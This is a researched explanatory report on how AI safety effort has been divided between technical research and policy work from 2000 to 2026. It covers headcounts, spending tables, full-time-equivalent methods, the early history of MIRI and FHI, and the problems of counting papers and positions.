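# How AI safety effort has been divided between technical research and policy work, 2000 to 2026

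## What is being counted, and in what units

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse, or people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. Technical researchers run experiments on language models, or work out mathematically how an agent with certain goals would behave, and try to build AI that does what its designers intend. Policy workers study and try to influence what companies and governments decide about AI, including how fast to build it, who must test it, and which uses to forbid.

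*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the field had about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 non-technical ones, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. By these figures, the technical share fell from three quarters to a little over half in three years. Whether it fell that far depends on what each number includes, and the people who make these counts have never agreed on that.

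### The kinds of work

Technical AI safety research is research on AI systems, or on the theory of them, meant to make them safe. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a neural network) and robustness (keeping a system's behaviour sound when someone tries to trick it). A researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, tries to trace which internal parts of a model produce a given answer.

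Strategy research is the study of how AI development may unfold and what should be done about it. A researcher at a group such as AI Impacts might ask whether AI will improve gradually or in a sudden jump. After a jump, only a few companies and governments could affect the outcome, so anyone trying to reduce the risk would do best to concentrate on them. Until about 2017, strategy research was the main kind of non-technical work.

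Policy work includes research on particular rules, such as whether to license AI developers or only make them disclose test results, and government jobs writing and applying the rules. A congressional staff member who works a proposal on AI testing into a bill does policy work. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* says that drafting language that holds up, and getting it past rival agencies, is often a bigger bottleneck than having good ideas. Legislative staff are easy to miss in a count. McAleese's list of organisations includes the European AI Office, with 50 people, but no legislature.

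Advocacy is work to persuade officials or the public. An organiser at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful systems, is an advocate. Policy researchers study which rule would work, while advocates try to get a particular rule adopted, and one organisation may employ both. Some organisations also do both technical and non-technical work. McAleese counts five people at the Center for AI Safety on the technical list and another five on the non-technical list, where it appears as an advocacy group.

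"Non-technical" covers everyone in the total who does not do technical research. This includes people who are not researchers, such as PauseAI organisers, so calling the whole total "AI safety researchers" is inaccurate.

### Work that falls on the line

A job can be classified as technical or non-technical by the skills it needs or by its purpose. The two criteria give the same answer for most jobs, but different answers for people who test models for dangerous abilities, people who forecast AI progress, and engineers who build the tools that regulators need.

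Sources classify the testing of AI models differently. An evaluator at METR, a non-profit organisation, sets a model long tasks to see how much it can do without human help. This takes programming and a good knowledge of machine learning, but it does not in itself make the model safer. It helps companies and governments decide whether to worry. McAleese counts this as technical work, with 31 people at METR, 19 at Apollo Research and 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute. *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* lists third-party auditing and evaluation as one of six large categories of governance work. Arb Research's annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), leaves out general tests of what models can do.

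Those three groups of testers total 100 people. Counting them as non-technical would lower McAleese's technical share from about 55 per cent to about 45, making most of the field non-technical. Any rule is also hard to apply consistently. McAleese splits the British institute, counting 25 governance staff as non-technical, but classes all of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as non-technical, although it also tests models.

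Forecasters use technical methods to answer strategic questions. Extrapolating the computing power that companies use in training requires statistics and some knowledge of chips, and people usually do it to learn how much time there is to prepare. Epoch AI, which does much of this work, has five people on McAleese's technical list and 20 on the other. *A summary of current work in AI governance* puts surveys of expert opinion on AI timelines under strategy. *Techies Wanted*, a guide for people with science and engineering backgrounds, lists forecasting among the technical research directions within AI policy, along with evaluations and mechanisms for governing computing power.

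Some engineering work supports regulation. If governments agreed to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, for example, somebody would have to find a way to check where the chips are and what they are running. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) call this work technical AI governance, meaning technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI. They class it as part of governance rather than AI safety because it does not aim to improve the safety of AI systems directly.

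Reuel and colleagues define their category broadly. It includes reliable evaluations and the prediction of future developments, so all the borderline work counts as governance. It also includes models that resist malicious modification, which most people would call robustness research, because such models would give governments more options for preventing misuse. Methods that make a system safer are included only if they also support governance, but someone counting papers would have a hard time telling which ones do.

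One rule probably can't serve every purpose. An organisation that wants to know how many machine learning engineers the field employs should sort by skill, which makes the chip engineer technical. But if it wants to know how much research is going into making the systems themselves safe, it should sort by aim, which puts the same engineer in governance.

### Why anyone wants the number

Most of these counts began as attempts to judge how neglected the problem is. One more person usually adds more to a field where few are working, because early workers can take up the most promising questions. Hilton (2023) made an estimate for this purpose in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, and a rough figure is enough for such a judgment. After about two days' work, the new total was a third higher than the old one, but Hilton judged that the difference hardly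 mattered for decisions because the field was tiny either way. One reader replied that the estimate did not show how many people there ought to be, or whether the field should grow by a quarter or a thousandfold. McAleese later suggested, from comparisons with past scientific projects, that a few thousand might be the minimum.

People also want to compare the number of safety workers with the number of people advancing AI. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts about 519,000 people in the United States who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems, as of March 2026. Earlier counts were much larger because they included people who only use AI tools at work or whose tasks AI may change. Dividing 519,000 by McAleese's combined total of 1,100 gives about 470 US developers for every safety worker in the world.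 Dividing by the 600 technical workers alone gives about 865. The larger ratio is the right one for comparing one kind of technical work with another, and using the combined total instead makes the gap look little more than half as wide as it is.

Even the larger ratio compares unlike things, since many of the 519,000 adapt or deploy models that others built. The gap is narrower inside the leading companies. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column carried by Mint in March 2026, reported that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai had identified 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about one in thirty.

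Finally, funders and job-seekers want to know where the next dollar or person should go. A combined total is of little use to them. A foundation choosing between an interpretability laboratory and a policy institute needs to know how much of each kind of work already exists, measured in the same unit.

### Money, papers and people

The technical share of AI safety effort can vary widely depending on whether people, money or papers are counted, even when every count is accurate. In a hypothetical field of 100 people, 60 do technical research and 40 do policy work and advocacy, so the technical share is 60 per cent of people. If each technical researcher costs $400,000 a year and each of the others costs $150,000, technical research takes 80 per cent of the money. If each technical researcher writes two papers a year and each of the others writes one every two years, technical research accounts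 for 86 per cent of the papers.

Measuring effort by money gives extra weight to well-paid company staff and to work that needs a lot of computing. Company spending is also hard to find out. For Google DeepMind, Arb Research could give only a figure for the whole laboratory, £1.3 billion in 2024, and noted that even this omitted most spending, such as the computing for the Gemini models. A tally of published foundation grants will miss company safety teams.

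Counting papers undercounts work that doesn't produce them, such as that of a PauseAI organiser or a congressional staff member, who may write none. *A summary of current work in AI governance* warns that much of what strategy researchers write stays unpublished, so its extent is difficult to see. Technical research has the same problem to a lesser degree. Arb Research went through a year's papers and forum posts on alignment, and concede that they mostly capture work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about.

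A count of people treats a campaigner and a company scientist equally, which is probably why it has become the usual measure. Its weakness is that the total depends on who is included. McAleese's technical list gives Anthropic 40 people. Some months later, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 119, using broad criteria that included fellows on temporary contracts and people with titles as vague as "member of technical staff". Anthropic told the Mint columnist that 119 was still materially too low, because safety was part of the work of all its key teams, but declined to give a number. Hilton also had to decide whom to count, and left out people still training for the field and engineers who had built systems that safety researchers might use, but not mainly for that purpose. Hilton estimated the number of staff in complementary roles separately,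 at about twice the number of people working on the problem directly, but this estimate was very uncertain.

Many people work on safety for only part of the week, so most counts use full-time equivalents, or FTE. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the standard international guide to research statistics, defines the FTE of research staff as the hours they actually spend on research in a period, usually a year, divided by the hours conventionally worked in that period. Two people at half time make one FTE, and nobody can count for more than one. The manual recommends this figure alongside a headcount because counting only people whose main job is research understates the effort, while counting everyone who does any research overstates it.

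Nobody collects data on the hours people work in AI safety, so the FTEs in these counts are guesses. McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn entries and recent output before making what the author calls an intuitive guess. The figures are least reliable for large companies, where many people may do some safety work without belonging to a safety team.

### One date, or all the years

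A headcount is the number of people working in a field at one date. Person-years measure the total work done in the field so far, where one person-year is one person working full time for one year. Ten people working full time for ten years contribute 100 person-years, as do 100 people working full time for one year.

For a single date the arithmetic is simple:

technical headcount = technical share × total headcount

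For a span of years, the multiplication has to come before the addition:

cumulative technical effort = the sum, over all the years, of (that year's technical share × that year's total headcount)

An invented field that grows fast while its technical share falls shows why the order matters.

| Year | Total FTE | Technical share | Technical FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| 2 | 80 | 75% | 60 |
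| 3 | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| Sum (person-years) | 400 | 57% | 228 |

The right average weights each year's technical share by that year's headcount. Year 3 holds 300 of the 400 person-years, so it carries three quarters of the weight, and the average comes to 57 per cent, or about 228 technical person-years. The plain average of the three shares is 72 per cent, which gives 287, about a quarter too many, because it counts the 20 people of year 1 as heavily as the 300 of year 3. Applying the latest share, 50 per cent, to all 400 person-years gives 200, which is too low because the earlier years were more technical.

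The share and the total must use the same unit and definition. In the field of 100 people above, multiplying the headcount by the technical share of papers would give 86 technical researchers, but there are only 60.

A headcount at one date is also an imperfect measure of a year's work when a field is growing quickly. If the invented field grew steadily from 80 people at the start of year 3 to 300 at the end, it averaged 190 people over the year. Using that average lowers the three-year total from 400 person-years to 290 but raises the technical share only from 57 to 60 per cent.

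## From two institutes to the first breakdown by spending, 2000 to 2017

As late as 2014, two small organisations did nearly all the work on AI safety, one in Berkeley, California, and the other at Oxford University. When Seb Farquhar made the first breakdown of the field's spending in 2017, he classified the Berkeley group as technical and the Oxford group as strategic. Those labels were roughly right for 2014, but both groups had spent years on other things, and their own staff could not always agree whether a paper was technical or strategic.

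### MIRI before 2013

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, describes its early years in MIRI's *2013 in Review*. Until 2004 the institute was just Eliezer Yudkowsky, who aimed to do technical work on what he called Friendly AI, an AI that could keep improving itself and still hold humane values. The institute then took on staff. By 2006 most of their effort was going into outreach, such as an annual conference called the Singularity Summit and a long series of essays by Yudkowsky called the Sequences, and this continued until early 2013.

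MIRI published little research from 2000 to 2012. Muehlhauser lists a few non-technical works on Friendly AI, some philosophical writing on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) and three "somewhat technical" papers. Yet he thought that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those years than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013. Most of that progress was unpublished, so a count of papers would miss it.

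### The turn to mathematics

In early 2013 MIRI's leaders decided to do less outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. MIRI (2013) gave mostly practical reasons. Good strategy research was hard to buy, because few people could do it and newcomers could not catch up on analysis that nobody had written up clearly. Mathematical problems were easier to share, because someone with the right training could quickly grasp a precisely stated problem and might work on it without caring about AI risk. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on one draft within hours of MIRI posting it. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge were also already doing more outreach, with prestige that MIRI could not match.

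One of the problems comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that acts only on proofs would therefore struggle to justify rewriting itself into a version that relies on the same kind of proofs, because it could not show that the new version's reasoning was sound. MIRI's researchers wanted to know how a self-improving system could get round this.

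They did much of this work at five workshops in 2013, which 35 researchers attended. Four of the workshops lasted a week, with 8 to 13 participants each. The fifth lasted three weeks, with 12 participants, most of whom left early. The headcount overstates the size of the technical field, because the workshops came to at most 79 person-weeks in total, or about a year and a half of one person's time.

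At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time employees. Yudkowsky was the only researcher, and the other four ran the organisation. Muehlhauser defended the ratio by arguing that people who could do the research were much harder to find than people who could relieve them of grant proposals and event planning. By headcount, MIRI was therefore 20 per cent technical if only researchers count, and 100 per cent technical if support staff are counted with the research they support.

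MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) took the change further: staff would finish a few strategy projects and then leave most such work to Oxford and others. The plan also described MIRI as the only place offering full-time jobs in Friendly AI research. MIRI doubled its research team in 2015 and stayed mainly technical until it turned to policy in 2024.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

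The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Its first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years, and that they sometimes had to work on less relevant subjects to pay the bills.

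FHI's members had discussed the risk from AI for years, but it became a main subject of their research only around 2011, so dating FHI's work on AI from its founding would include about six years of research mostly on other subjects. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) in 2009, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. That chapter became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. FHI also received funding for other subjects after 2011, including £0.9m from Amlin, a reinsurance company, between 2013 and 2016 to study risks that insurers create by relying on the same models of catastrophe.

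Most of FHI's AI work was on strategic questions, such as how fast machines might overtake people, what happens when rival teams race, and whether developers should publish their results. But it also hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. This seems to conflict with MIRI's 2014 statement that nobody else offered jobs in Friendly AI research, unless that term covers only MIRI's own kind of research.

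By 2016 the technical side was substantial. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* opens with technical safety and reports weekly meetings with researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau had worked out how to let people repeatedly interrupt certain learning agents without affecting what the agents learn. The review also describes papers on AI strategy, evidence to the UK Parliament, and work on biotechnology and on humanity's long-run prospects. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later became Coefficient Giving, described FHI as a centre for strategic analysis in a March 2017 grant write-up, *Future of Humanity Institute*, and judged FHI's proficiency in machine learning to be somewhat limited.

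### Why early work is hard to label

In 2013 Yudkowsky published "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a paper on whether an AI that improves itself would gain ability slowly or quickly. He called the subject the first open problem in Friendly AI, while Muehlhauser listed the paper under strategic work in MIRI's *2013 in review* (2014). Both classifications are reasonable, because the answer affects what a designer has to guard against and how much time everyone else would have to react.

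Some problems on the technical agenda were still philosophical. MIRI's 2013 strategy separated the mathematical problems of Friendly AI from philosophical ones that nobody could yet state precisely, such as working out what people would value if they knew more. Its staff hoped to turn the philosophical problems into mathematical ones, as Claude Shannon had done with the idea of information. An essay on human values might therefore be the first step of a technical project or might lead nowhere, and a person classifying it at the time could not tell which. A MIRI participant in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* also expected certain strategic insights to come only from doing the technical research.

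Classifying work by its author does not help much either. FHI had hired Armstrong for technical work, but he was the first author of "Racing to the Precipice", which models competing AI teams that skimp on safety to win. MIRI listed the paper among its own strategic papers.

Item counts are a poor guide to how MIRI divided its effort in 2013, the year it turned to technical research. Muehlhauser's lists contain 51 public items of strategic or explanatory work and 12 of Friendly AI research, so 19 per cent of the items were technical. But 16 of the 51 were interviews, which took a few hours of staff time each, and 14 were short posts, which took 5 to 25 hours each. One technical paper on self-modifying agents took about two months of researchers' time.

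### What Farquhar counted

Farquhar worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford organisation that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Farquhar published *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* on 1 February 2017 and a revised version six days later. It aimed to show what the field was made of and how that had changed. Farquhar chose to measure spending because it was easier to assess than people or results, but acknowledged that those might matter more.

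The study covers organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. It includes projects that described themselves that way or that people in the field pointed out. Farquhar left out near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science on checking and controlling software, however useful the latter might prove. The shares therefore describe a self-identified community and omit some technical and non-technical work that bore on the safety of AI.

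The text mentions more than 50 organisations, but the underlying data, which Farquhar had linked to, contain 45 projects at 33 organisations. A reader asked for the list of organisations, and nobody in the thread supplied it. Farquhar classified the larger projects from their websites and the grants from their abstracts.

For an organisation that worked only partly on AI safety, Farquhar estimated the relevant fraction from its mix of projects. This matters most for FHI. The data list $0.80m for FHI in 2014, somewhat less than the budget of about $1m that Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports for 2013. For 2016 they list $1.20m for FHI and its new Strategic AI Research Centre combined. FHI was spending about £1m a year by then, or roughly $1.23m at the exchange rate Open Philanthropy used in its grant. So Farquhar deducted almost nothing for biotechnology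 and FHI's other subjects, which probably makes the 2016 strategy figure too high.

Company spending was harder to find. Farquhar asked some of the researchers, and others outside the companies, how much of their time they spent on safety, then assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. The estimate of $1.60m for companies in 2016 is therefore equivalent to about five full-time researchers.

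In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, began distributing $10m from Elon Musk in research grants. Because universities spend grants slowly, Farquhar also assumed that recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37 per cent of each grant in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. This assumption greatly affects the estimated growth in spending but barely changes the split between technical and policy work. If Farquhar had counted every grant except the one for FHI's strategy centre in full in 2015, total spending would have fallen from about $8.0m in 2015 to $4.8m in 2016. The technical share would still have been 71 or 72 per cent in both years, because technical work received roughly the same share of the grants.

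### The table

Farquhar's table gives these figures, in millions of dollars. The last two rows follow from the others.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical, companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical, non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| **All technical** | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 | 5.66 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
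| Ethics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | not given |
| **Total** | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |
| Technical share | 54% | 72% | 71% | 62% |
| Strategy share | 46% | 28% | 23% | 24% |

The technical share rose by 18 percentage points in 2015 and then held steady. Technical spending grew by $1.40m in 2015, half from MIRI's growth and half from the first company researchers, while strategy spending grew by only $0.13m. Strategy's share kept falling in 2016, but new spending on ethics, outreach and rationality training offset the decline. Total non-technical spending slightly more than doubled that year, from $0.93m to $1.90m, while technical spending slightly less than doubled.

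Farquhar writes that strategy budgets grew by about 20 per cent in 2016, but the study's table shows growth of 61 per cent. The underlying data agree with the table. FHI's strategy centre added $0.37m and eight smaller projects added $0.30m, while the budget for the rest of FHI fell by $0.10m. Strategy budgets grew by 16 per cent in 2015, so Farquhar may have had the wrong year in mind, or the sentence may be based on an earlier set of figures. Growth of 20 per cent would have put the technical share for 2016 at 75 per cent instead of 71.

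The 2017 forecast has a similar problem. Its lines add up to $9.06m, but the table gives a total of $9.09m and the text gives $10.5m. Farquhar says the charts, unlike the table, include a guess of $1m for the Center for Applied Rationality, a MIRI spin-off that teaches methods of reasoning. Adding it brings the total to about $10.1m, which leaves about $0.4m unexplained. Technical research makes up 62 per cent of the table's total but only 54 per cent of $10.5m. Farquhar called the 2017 data a very loose guess, and they are poor evidence that the technical share was about to fall.

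The ethics and outreach rows appear to be swapped. In the underlying data, the $1.10m forecast for 2017 is for ethics, mostly $0.5m each for a new centre at Cambridge and for Carnegie Mellon University. This fits better with Farquhar's remark elsewhere that the field had little outreach. Both rows are non-technical, so the swap does not affect the technical share.

### How firm the shares are

Farquhar put all of MIRI's budget on the technical side and all of FHI's on the strategy side, while noting that both did significant outreach and that FHI did some technical work. *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI* includes a research post for someone with expertise in the technical aspects of AI safety. If a quarter of the money listed under FHI went to technical work, the technical share was 66 per cent in 2014 and 76 per cent in 2016, a rise of 10 points instead of 17. Moving a fifth of MIRI's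 2016 budget out of the technical column to account for its outreach would instead lower that year's share to 66 per cent.

Leaving out the Center for Applied Rationality makes a bigger difference. It spent $920,000 in 2015, but the table lists nothing for it that year and only $40,000 for 2016. Counting it in full would cut the technical share for 2015 from 72 to 56 per cent, almost back to the 2014 level. Most people would not count a course in reasoning as AI safety work, so leaving it out seems right to me as a matter of definition. But the 2017 charts include it in full, so they are not comparable with the figures for earlier years.

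DeepMind's figure for 2016 also looks too high. Farquhar entered $1m, enough to fund a little over three researchers for a full year, but noted that most of them had arrived at the very end of the year. If DeepMind spent no more on safety in 2016 than the $0.40m entered for 2015, the technical share was 68 per cent.

### People behind the money

The study gives end-of-2016 headcounts for only a few groups, all of them technical. MIRI had 7 research fellows. DeepMind probably had the equivalent of 3 to 4 full-time staff, and OpenAI and Google Brain, another of Google's AI laboratories, probably had 0.5 to 1.5. The spending data suggest that the low figure is for Google Brain and the high one for OpenAI. There is no comparable figure for strategy, and estimates of how many people worked in the whole field in 2015 came only later.

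Even so, the headcounts show why the technical share of people was probably lower than the technical share of money. If everyone outside the companies cost $100,000 a year, the $3.06m of technical money outside the companies would pay for about 31 people, and the $1.90m of non-technical money for 19. Adding the five company researchers gives 36 technical people out of 55, or 65 per cent, compared with 71 per cent of the money.

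The true gap may have been wider, because MIRI was expensive too. Its $1.75m budget came to $250,000 per research fellow, though it also paid for support staff. Counting MIRI as 7 people, rather than the 17 or 18 its budget would cover at $100,000 each, lowers the technical share of people to about 57 per cent. FHI, by contrast, had around 24 people on about £1m a year, but that number includes support staff and associates, some of whom had jobs elsewhere.

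Farquhar knew that several researchers had moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, and that someone who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI might cost about ten times as much in the data without doing ten times as much work. Farquhar also counted FHI salaries as strategy and DeepMind salaries as technical, so a researcher who moved from FHI to DeepMind would raise the technical share even if their work stayed the same. Jan Leike, who did technical research, joined FHI in 2016 and later made that move.

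### Why non-technical funding lagged

Farquhar concluded that non-technical funding had not kept up with the growth of the field. This is true for 2014 to 2016 as a whole, when technical spending grew nearly fivefold and non-technical spending a little more than twofold, but the lag arose entirely in 2015.

Farquhar's explanation was that the route into non-technical work was harder to specify, and so harder to improve. Someone who wanted to do technical research could start from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by researchers at Google Brain and elsewhere that listed problems to work on. A reader of Farquhar's study asked what AI strategy research was and whether it had a similar list. The replies suggested Bostrom's book, a paper by Yudkowsky and a list of questions that Muehlhauser had posted in 2014. MIRI had the same difficulty in 2013, when it found strategy research hard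 to buy. Max Dalton, another Oxford researcher, later built a mathematical model of how money and people turn into progress on safety. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, this model also suited technical projects best, because their results are easier to track.

A shortage of trained people only partly explains the difference between technical and non-technical spending, because some of the money was never likely to go to non-technical work. Farquhar's company figures cover only technical teams, which accounted for half of the growth in technical spending in 2015. Funders also had doubts about advocacy. In its 2015 survey of the field, Open Philanthropy called it premature to press for regulation while the risks and policy options were poorly understood. Farquhar observed that the organisations were also holding back on outreach for fear of framing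 the issue badly.

Farquhar proposed a master's or doctoral course in AI strategy and policy to bring people into the field. FHI recruited Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, who set up its Governance of AI Program in 2017. The programme grew into FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021 to become an independent organisation.

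## Counting names and papers, 2017 to 2021

Nobody seems to have repeated Farquhar's study of spending in the years that followed. In June 2022, a reader of tlevin's *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (2022), a forum post urging effective altruists into technical work, was still wishing for a systematic study like Farquhar's. In the meantime, people who wanted to know the size of the field quoted rough headcounts, most of which covered only technical researchers. They could also consult AI Watch, a public register of names that seldom recorded what kind of work anyone did. A database that sorted papers into technical and non-technical appeared at the end of 2020.

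### The quoted headcounts

| Year | Figure | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 30 | researchers at AI safety groups, probably technical only |
| 2017 | fewer than 100 | people working on how to make AI safe |
| 2018 | around 50 | technical researchers |
| September 2018 | 37, plus MIRI's staff | safety researchers |
| 2020 | about 50 | full-time technical researchers |
| 2021 | fewer than 100 | full-time technical alignment researchers |
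| 2021 | 450 | highly engaged effective altruists working on AI safety |

McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, traces the figure of 30 to a Twitter thread by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. Todd wrote the thread in 2022 to show that the field was not yet crowded, with about ten groups of about ten researchers each, against more than 100,000 people working on AI capabilities. The 30 is therefore a retrospective figure for 2017, and the comparison with capabilities suggests that it covers only technical researchers. It is plausible, since Farquhar's spending data imply between 25 and 36 technical people in 2016, depending on how one counts MIRI. 80,000 Hours itself published the looser figure of fewer than 100 in 2017.

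The figure of 50 for 2020 is the most clearly defined. McAleese takes it from a Vox article, where it refers to the number of people worldwide working full-time on technical AI safety.

For 2018, tlevin cites "around 50" as evidence of the number of technical researchers. This may be the September tally of 37 plus MIRI's staff, which would equal 50 if MIRI had 13 people. But "safety researchers" could include people who study strategy, and "staff" could include people who do no research. MIRI's size is also uncertain. It had 40 people by one 2020 count, but its website listed nine research staff in 2022. Adding these figures to the 37 gives a possible 2018 total of anywhere from 46 to 77.

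These figures are too rough to show growth. Taken literally, they would mean that the field grew by two thirds in a year, from 30 in 2017 to 50 in 2018, and was still at 50 in 2020.

None of the technical figures has a non-technical counterpart for the same year. The 450 effective altruists probably include many people who worked on safety part-time or as a hobby, so the 350 left after subtracting the 100 technical researchers of 2021 cannot all be counted as policy workers.

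### AI Watch

AI Watch is a website on which Issa Rice tracks people and organisations in the AI safety community. The basic entry is a position that a person holds or has held at an organisation, with fields for its start and end dates, the subject of the work (technical research, strategy, policy and so on) and its relation to AI safety. If all the fields were filled in, anyone could calculate the share of positions that were technical in any year by sorting those held on a given date by subject.

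In the June 2024 version, 8,928 of the 9,061 positions, or 98.5 per cent, have no subject. Of the 133 that do, 49 are technical research, one is strategy and one is policy. Technical research makes up 96 per cent of those 51, but that share reflects only which entries someone had labelled. Rice warns that the breakdown by subject will be useful only in the future.

The dates are more complete, but 1,109 positions have no start date and 6,172 have no end date. A blank end date can mean that the person still holds the position or that nobody recorded the departure. If every blank meant the former, about 3,700 positions would have been filled at the end of 2020, more than seventy times Vox's count of technical researchers. Dropping the positions without an end date would be no better, because that would remove everyone still in the job.

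The number of positions also differs from the number of safety workers. The register lists 363 people under OpenAI, apparently staff of all kinds, and lists the alignment researcher Paul Christiano under ten organisations. In 2020 it listed 778 people, but many were inactive or worked on other existential risks, and its last big update had been in 2018. Hilton later used the register as one input to the 80,000 Hours estimate, judging the number of safety workers at each organisation by hand.

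### Sorting papers

In December 2020 Riedel and Deibel released a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, which roughly means AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They wanted to help donors judge organisations by their research output.

Riedel and Deibel counted a paper if it was motivated by the problem of getting good outcomes from transformative AI and contributed something substantive on that problem. It did not have to mention transformative AI, since some researchers avoid the term for the sake of appearances. They left out any paper that somebody would probably have written even without concern about transformative AI, which excluded most work on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model). They also left out popular articles, because they wanted work written for other researchers, but they did not require peer review.

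They then sorted the papers into two categories. Technical safety covers the design and understanding of AI systems, including alignment, robustness and the theory of how an agent should make decisions. Meta safety includes forecasting, governance, policy and deployment strategy. Philosophy papers can fall into either category. A paper on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice, counts as technical because the answer affects how to design an agent. A paper on how society should deploy AI counts as meta safety. The meta category is narrower than non-technical work because it excludes campaigning and drafting laws.

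The database is close to complete only for the papers, books and reports that 17 safety-focused organisations produced between 2016 and 2020, which make up about 360 items. Riedel and Deibel asked the organisations for lists of their work, and nearly all replied. About 570 other items, including blog posts, older papers and work from elsewhere, were collected less systematically.

DeepMind, OpenAI, FHI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley produced the most technical papers. FHI's place among them is another reason to doubt Farquhar's decision to count its whole budget as strategy, at least for the years after 2016.

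### The missing technical papers of 2020

In the core of the database, the number of technical papers fell by almost a third from 2019 to 2020, while the number of meta safety papers did not. Riedel and Deibel chart both categories for all five years, but their text gives exact numbers only for technical papers in the last two years, under three definitions.

| Technical work included | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
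|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from the 17 safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Formal papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Blog posts and other web content as well | 125 | 161 | +29% |

A fall of this size can change the split even if nobody moves from technical work to policy. If the 17 organisations had produced a hypothetical 40 meta safety papers in each year, the technical share would have dropped from 65 to 56 per cent in twelve months.

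Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall. They suspected that they had missed recent papers, because researchers take time to report new work to their organisations and a review article cannot cite papers that came out after it. But that delay should have affected both categories. The pandemic was another possible cause, since most of the drop was in conference papers, but meta safety conference papers increased. Riedel and Deibel dated a preprint by its first appearance and then moved it to the year it was published, which should have raised the 2020 count by adding some older work. For example, a MIRI paper available since 2017 was counted in 2020.

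Researchers may also have published elsewhere. Technical papers from outside the 17 organisations rose from 19 to 32, offsetting more than half of the drop of 23 within them, and the total including web content also rose. Neither increase is strong evidence, because coverage outside those organisations was patchy and a blog post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper. MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research by default, but that can't be the main cause of the drop, because the number of papers also fell at all four of the largest contributors.

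Meta safety may have held up partly because the list of organisations includes CSET, which opened in 2019 and had its first full year in 2020. A new policy institute adds reports only to the meta safety category. Riedel and Deibel cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from any of the data.

### Whose papers count as safety

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, objected that the database favoured organisations known for safety. It included AugMix, a paper led by the doctoral student Dan Hendrycks on making image classifiers more robust. It left out another Hendrycks paper from the same year, which set a standard test of robustness and had four times as many citations. Steinhardt wrote that the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind, and that this bias would hurt junior researchers most. He also noted that the database lacked two influential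 papers on verification, which means proving that a neural network will behave within set limits.

Riedel agreed that the list leaned towards safety organisations, and explained that asking them for their papers was the easiest way to find any. Riedel added the papers Steinhardt had named, but expected to drop them at the next review because people would have written them anyway. Steinhardt answered that about half of DeepMind's papers in the database would then have to go too, because they covered nearly identical topics, and that most of the papers from DeepMind and CHAI would fail the same test. Riedel was willing to drop most of those.

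That reassured Steinhardt about fairness to younger researchers, but the two still disagreed about which papers help to make transformative AI safe. Steinhardt thought that early work which opened a productive line of research should qualify, whatever had motivated it. Riedel was open to that, but was not an expert and could not tell from an abstract which papers had mattered.

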